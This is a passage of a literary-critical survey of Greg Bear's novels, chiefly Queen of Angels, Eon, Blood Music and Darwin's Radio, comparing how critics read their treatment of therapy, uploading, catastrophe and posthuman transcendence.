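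Blatchford could answer that Bear gives the criticism to characters readers have reason to distrust. Goldsmith is a murderer. Soulavier works for a dictator whose country makes hellcrowns, devices that invade the mind to inflict pain, and smuggles them to America, where the vigilante Selectors use them. The strongest evidence against therapy is Goldsmith's friend Richard Fettle, who recovers by his own efforts. But Bear writes that Fettle had "therapied himself", and Fettle feels that this was how it was supposed to be. He reaches much the same condition that the treatment promises, even though he rejects it. Bear seems to object to some of the means of producing well-ordered minds much more than to the aim, and on that point Blatchford is nearer the truth than his critic.

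The thesis says Bear is neutral about Hispaniola, but it is less neutral itself. It calls the island an outstanding "practopia", the futurist Alvin Toffler's word for a society that is imperfect but attainable and better than ours, and cites its schools, economy and refusal to impose therapy. But Toffler's definition excludes societies that are ruthlessly antidemocratic or inherently militarist, and Yardley has made the island's young people into soldiers. His police, the Uncles, recall the Tonton Macoute, the militia of the Haitian dictator François Duvalier. Shalizi's description seems better. *De nos fabula*, his review of the sequel, lists "awful Third World military dictatorships" among the subjects of *Queen of Angels*.

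Still, the comparison between the two countries raises the question Jill asks. Soulavier says that punishment does wrongdoers a favour by alerting their souls to error, and that nobody can change a man's soul. Punishment in this sense treats the offender as a self who could have done otherwise, while therapy treats the offender as a mind with a fault to repair. Jill looks for selfhood in the idea of retribution just when its society is trying to replace retribution with therapy. Neither critic makes much of this, but it connects the machine plot to the politics better than a contest between two governments does. It doesn't justify the hellcrown, which hurts people without giving them any reason to think they were wrong.

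Blatchford later became more critical of the whole genre. In *An Analysis of Selected "Cyberpunk" Works by William Gibson* (2005), he argues that cyberpunk imagery easily serves conservative ends and that even Gibson's broad philosophy was implicitly conservative. If he is right about Gibson, Bear had less radicalism to invert than was assumed in the 1994 article.

### Vodou and the "white" island

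The islanders discuss Yardley, a white Englishman, in racial terms. One says that people had taken him for a *noir blanc*, a white man who was black inside, but that he is white clear through and has made Hispaniola white as well. The speaker means that money, medicine and machines have displaced the gods, to whom people now pay only lip service. Like Duvalier, Yardley plays at being Baron Samedi, the vodou spirit of the dead, but the act no longer works.

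The thesis is informative about Duvalier, who did adopt the Baron's image to frighten people. But it largely accepts the islanders' colour terms as factual, linking Yardley's "white" side with reason, education and technology, and his "black" side with brutality and superstition. The plot gives little support for this division, since the hellcrown is both the island's most brutal product and one of its most advanced. The islanders' use of "white" can also be read as an accusation about what they have lost to tourism and foreign money. Soulavier uses the word that way when he calls the belief that one can change a man's soul a "white man's illusion".

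That remark applies to Burke, who enters Goldsmith's mind with the tools of psychology and comes out with part of the illness. Burke avoids the word "possession" because of its connotations. A believer in vodou might have been better prepared, since vodou has long had an account of how another being can take over a person. Shalizi praises Bear for using Jung without being used by him, and it is fair to ask whether Bear managed the same with vodou. He takes it seriously enough to let it compete with psychology as an explanation, but he has a dictator's staff do much of the explaining.

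## Career and genre studies: Eon, catastrophe and the question of warning or celebration

John Clute thinks Bear kept returning to one kind of ending, in which life or mind passes beyond the universe it started in. In his SF Encyclopedia entry, last updated in October 2025, Clute finds this already in Bear's first novel, *Hegira* (1979), where a cluster of artificial worlds is meant to carry life past the end of time into whatever comes next. Such an escape to a state beyond the human is usually called transcendence. Bear seems to welcome it in *Blood Music*, but less clearly in his other books.

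### Clute and the victory of information

Clute says one might call the plague in *Blood Music* "ultimately benign". That description depends on the plague's result, which is good only if the people who dissolved still exist among the noocytes. Clute doesn't argue that they do, and a short encyclopedia entry is hardly the place for that argument.

He also approves of a comparison between the novel's close and the climax of Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953). As Matthews describes Clarke's novel, the invading alien Overlords prepare human children to join the Overmind, a merging of many races that "long ago" left "the tyranny of matter" behind. The last human watches the children rise in a column of fire. The two endings match closely, since Bear's noocytes also merge and leave matter.

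The two novels differ more in how they reach their endings. Clarke's adults learn that they are the last generation of *Homo sapiens* and must watch their children go. Bear's cells take the adults too, and Bernard even sends back reports. The Overlords supervise the change in Clarke's novel, while Vergil starts it by accident in Bear's. Bear removes much of the grief from Clarke's ending, so a critic who finds *Blood Music* too consoling, as Suvin does, could use the same comparison against it.

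Clute is more tentative about *Queen of Angels*. He senses a coming transformation in it, and suggests that the novel "may perhaps" show one moment in an epic that will end, as *Blood Music* did, in the total victory of information. Jill and AXIS fit this reading fairly well. But the sequel, *Slant* (1997), makes such a victory look unappealing. In Clute's summary, its people live under constant therapeutic manipulation, and sharing their lives at the molecular level drives many of them insane. He seems to be describing where Bear's imagination tended to go rather than what Bear recommended.

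### How much criticism of Eon there is

*Eon* has attracted little academic criticism, and no scholarly article seems to be devoted to it. Gérard Klein's *Préface (Éon)* (1994) accompanies a French paperback edition. Otherwise the main discussions are by Clute, who gives the series one long paragraph, and Peter Nicholls, who edited the 1993 edition of the encyclopedia with him. Neither offers a detailed study of City Memory or the Geshels.

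*Big Dumb Objects and Cosmic Enigmas* (Nicholls 2000) is based on a talk about twenty hard science fiction classics that Nicholls had recently reread, including *Eon*, its sequel and its prequel. He warns that he refers to the books without analysing them in detail. His subject is the Big Dumb Object, a vast and mysterious artefact, usually alien, that characters find and try to understand. The phrase came from the critic Roz Kaveney, and Nicholls put it in the encyclopedia as an April Fool's joke before realising that such objects were close to the heart of the genre's appeal. The corridor in *Eon* is the biggest object on his list because it is infinite, while Clarke's spaceship Rama, to which Clute says *Eon* owes an obvious debt, is 50 kilometres long.

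Nicholls argues that space makes people feel small and unimportant, and that these artefacts concentrate the feeling. One of his examples is the psychological effect of the tunnel's discovery on Bear's explorers. He calls this kind of sublimity dehumanizing. But he thinks the effort to understand such an object may also help people to transcend themselves, and that the yearning to do so is real even if transcendence may not be. He also says that nearly every writer on his list becomes embarrassingly florid when trying to imagine what transcendence would feel like.

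*Eon* fits his account of the feeling better than his account of the object. The Way is not alien, since its builders were human, and it is not exactly dumb, since they left libraries behind. Patricia Vasquez and her colleagues feel small beside something that people like themselves went on to make, which makes the tunnel part of Bear's posthumanism as well as part of the setting.

Nicholls and Clute, the two editors, disagree about transcendence, and this affects how to read Clute's verdict on *Eon*. Nicholls recalls a 1991 review in which Clute attacked the critics Alexei and Cory Panshin for their callow devotion to a "reified wet-dream". Clute calls *Eon* "more conventional and more enthralling" than *Blood Music*. He finds it conventional partly because it retreats markedly from the nearly religious feeling that information theory brings out in Bear. Given his attack on the Panshins,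 he may be expressing some relief here rather than complaining, since he goes on to call *Eon* perhaps the best-constructed epic of cosmology yet written in the field. The retreat is temporary, because the second volume takes up the end of the entire universe.

### Uploads, bodies and parties

Clute says little about the uploads themselves beyond calling the culture of Axis City "Upload- and Avatar-riddled". He says more about the factions. He cites their first quarrel, in the 1978 story, as an example of how Bear's fiction of that period shows a civilization trying to balance ancient moral imperatives against a nearly infinite power to transform the universe.

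*Eon* seems balanced too. Neither party defeats the other, and the final split doesn't follow party lines, because some Geshels leave with the Naderites. Clute credits Bear's politics in general with "a lack of dreadful simplicity", and this ending is a fair example of it.

About a decade after *How We Became Posthuman*, Hayles returned to uploading in *H-: Wrestling with Transhumanism*, an essay that Metanexus published online and that also appeared in the 2011 collection *Transhumanism and Its Critics*. She complains that transhumanists discuss uploading as though only the individual mattered, and rarely ask who would get access to it or what conflicts it would cause. She doesn't discuss *Eon*, but the novel's rationed bodies and party politics would have made it a good example.

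Her own example, Greg Egan's *Permutation City*, is grimmer. Its copied minds find it unbearable to be computer programs, and they kill themselves, or try to, within fifteen minutes of waking. Bear's citizens, by contrast, take City Memory more or less for granted. A sceptic could call that a failure of imagination, though people eventually get used to most technologies.

Matthews raises the problem that copies of a mind diverge as their experiences differ. In Dennis Taylor's Bobiverse novels, every copy of the original Bob has a somewhat different personality, and they don't always get on. In *Eon*, reabsorbing the partial copies neatly avoids this problem for the citizen who sent them out. It's less clear how this benefits the partial, which may not want to be reabsorbed.

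Matthews also notices that stories of transcendence often leave behind an underclass of people who couldn't or wouldn't change, and present them as something like noble savages. The Naderites are unwilling to change, but they aren't an underclass, because they have enough power to leave with a section of the city. The people in *Eon* with reason to feel left behind are the twentieth-century humans' immediate descendants on Earth, who have no implants and, after the war, little civilization.

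### Catastrophes that lead nowhere better

Roger Luckhurst has written twice about Bear's work as a whole. His 2007 article, "Catastrophism, American Style", takes up nineteen pages of *The Yearbook of English Studies*, and his 2009 piece, "Greg Bear", takes up six pages of the reference book *Fifty Key Figures in Science Fiction*. The open catalogue records for both pieces give publication details but no summary of his argument, so neither piece can count as evidence on whether Bear was warning or celebrating.

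In *The Forge of God* (1987), an alien attack destroys the Earth. Clute found the relentlessness of the destruction "darkly exhilarating", and a useful corrective to the assumption in most hard science fiction that the fittest will survive any disaster. The sequel, *Anvil of Stars* (1992), makes the loss less bleak by sending a few young survivors on a mission of revenge. Nothing in Clute's account suggests a higher state that makes up for the loss. Bear published *The Forge of God* two years after *Blood Music*, so he evidently didn't think the end of the world had to lead to something better.

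The nuclear war in *Eon* comes from an ordinary Cold War quarrel, and knowing about it in advance doesn't prevent it. If Bear is warning anyone, it is probably the governments of 1985, since neither uploads nor altered bodies cause the war, and the posthumans come back to an Earth already in nuclear winter.

### Is Blood Music a horror story?

In *Technophobia!*, Dinello (2005) gives the harshest reading of *Blood Music*. He says the novel takes the horror of intelligent, self-replicating nanomachines to its extreme, "the termination of the natural world". This reading supports a thesis about the whole genre. According to the publisher's description of *Technophobia!*, scientists promise a posthuman heaven, while science fiction writers expect the end of human freedom, values and identity.

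Dinello followed the novel long past the outbreak of the plague. In his notes, four of the seven page references to the novel fall between pages 197 and 219 of the Ace paperback.

His chapter on viruses suggests why the later scenes might not have changed his mind. In it, he compares technology to a parasite that takks control of its host, and the host's contentment does not reassure him. He discusses the duplicates in *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* as an image of dehumanization. He also says that Margaret Atwood, whose novel *Oryx and Crake* has a cheerful race of designed humans, sees engineered happiness as a "demented, destructive vision". By that standard, the rebuilt relatives who reassure Suzy may be the most frightening thing in *Blood Music*.

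The parasite comparison only partly fits. Dinello uses "virus" for any dangerous microbe, but the noocytes descend from Vergil's own white blood cells, which normally fight infection. Dinello also writes that corporations in science fiction never use their inventiveness to do good, and tend to make weapons or ruin the earth. Genetron doesn't fit this pattern well, because the cells were Vergil's unauthorised project.

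Sententia (2007) quotes Dinello's verdict to disagree with it. Her talk appeared in a nanotechnology journal published by Terasem, a movement that hopes technology will overcome death, so she could expect a sympathetic audience. She grants that visions like Bear's frighten people and that the change means losing individuality and the self, but adds that it also means "the loss of selfishness". She says Bear's readers can consider the colony of cells as a "next, or even desirable step" for the species. She thinks such an alien future gives the public a safe way to think about the ethics of new technologies.

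She claims only that readers can consider the change desirable. She also relies on the ending, but she gets it wrong. She describes the living skin covering the whole planet and floating off into space as a thinking membrane, whereas in the novel the noocytes reorganise one continent and then shrink out of matter altogether. She also says that most commentators read *Blood Music* as a horror story, but Dinello is her only example, and neither Clute nor Hayles reads it that way.

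Dinello and Sententia disagree about whether losing a separate self is a harm that nothing afterwards can make good. Dinello treats the end of human identity as a disaster in itself, while Sententia treats it as a loss that can be worth accepting. Stopping at the horror could explain a disagreement about the 1983 novelette, which ends there, but both critics know that the cells go on to something stranger in the novel.

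The cells' powers of persuasion complicate both views. In *Believing in the Disease*, Cohn argues that the virus has replaced the atomic bomb in science fiction as "the promise of both total destruction and total change". He mentions *Blood Music* only in a list, and his main example is Geoff Ryman's *The Child Garden*, in which viruses make people honest, polite and agreed on everything. Cohn says that power today works less by A acting on B than by B learning to identify with A, which describes Bernard's conversion in *Blood Music* rather well. Ryman's heroine, Milena, resists some of the viruses and keeps a part of herself that the state cannot absorb. Suzy's blood gives her similar accidental protection, but she eventually accepts the change.

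Bear told Thacker in *Tech Flesh 2* that some people see a scary horror novel and others a tale of religious transcendence, and that to him it was both, because "change is both scary and enlightening". He also said that the novel forces us to meet all our aspects in a democratic debate that includes the voices of the body, and that "most of us get voted out of office". But "democratic" is a generous description of cells whose antibodies kill dissenters, and a forced vote that most people lose sounds closer to Dinello's view than to Clute's.

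### Darwin's Radio and the fear of successors

In the same interview, Bear connected *Blood Music* with his later novel *Darwin's Radio* (1999). Both came from his belief that DNA is in some sense "smart", but he drew back from the more extreme inventions in *Darwin's Radio*. It is a contemporary story with a lot of debate about biology, and its posthumans are children.

Hayles describes the plot in her Metanexus essay. SHEVA, an ancient virus in the human genome, becomes active in response to stress and alters fetuses. The first pregnancy always miscarries at the end of three months, but by then the malformed fetus has released an egg, which starts a second pregnancy without further sex. Many men refuse to believe this, and violence against women rises around the world. Riots follow, and SHEVA children and their parents lose their civil rights. The story centres on Mitch and Kaye, who knowingly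 have a SHEVA child, Stella Nova, and try to protect her.

Hayles admits that one could accuse Bear of sensationalism, given how much he relies on aborted fetuses, deformed babies and witch-hunts. But she credits him with recognising how much conflict would follow if children appeared who were so superior to their parents that they would obviously replace them. She thinks transhumanists leave out this kind of social upheaval.

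Her defence of *Blood Music*'s optimism, that the individual seems to survive, does not apply to *Darwin's Radio*. Mitch and Kaye remain human while they love and raise a posthuman child whose kind will eventually supplant theirs. Hayles mentions *Childhood's End* alongside the novel as another story about children who become a successor species, and in this respect Clarke's book is closer to *Darwin's Radio* than to *Blood Music*. Bear also brings back the grief he had mostly left out of *Blood Music* in 1985. Clute also finds melancholy in the two Darwin novels, although in his summary humanity needs the new species to deal with the mess humans have made of the world.

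Hayles concludes that novels like this one "enact" critiques of transhumanism. The philosopher Russell Blackford (not to be confused with Blatchford) replied on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) that this goes too far. He accepts that such stories may criticise naive optimism, but not that they criticise transhumanism itself. Writers need danger and suspense, so they have a reason to make technology go wrong whatever they think of it, and a menacing technology can still be alluring. His objection applies even more strongly to Dinello, whose case depends on treating fictional disasters as warnings.

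*Darwin's Radio* is an odd book to use against technology, because nobody engineers SHEVA. In *Darwin's Radio and Wild Seed*, the blogger jpweakland (2012) points out that humans don't control the change, which arises from a system connecting their genes to their environment. Much of the cruelty in the story comes from frightened people with ordinary genes, and Bear seems less worried about the new children than about what their neighbours and governments will do to them.
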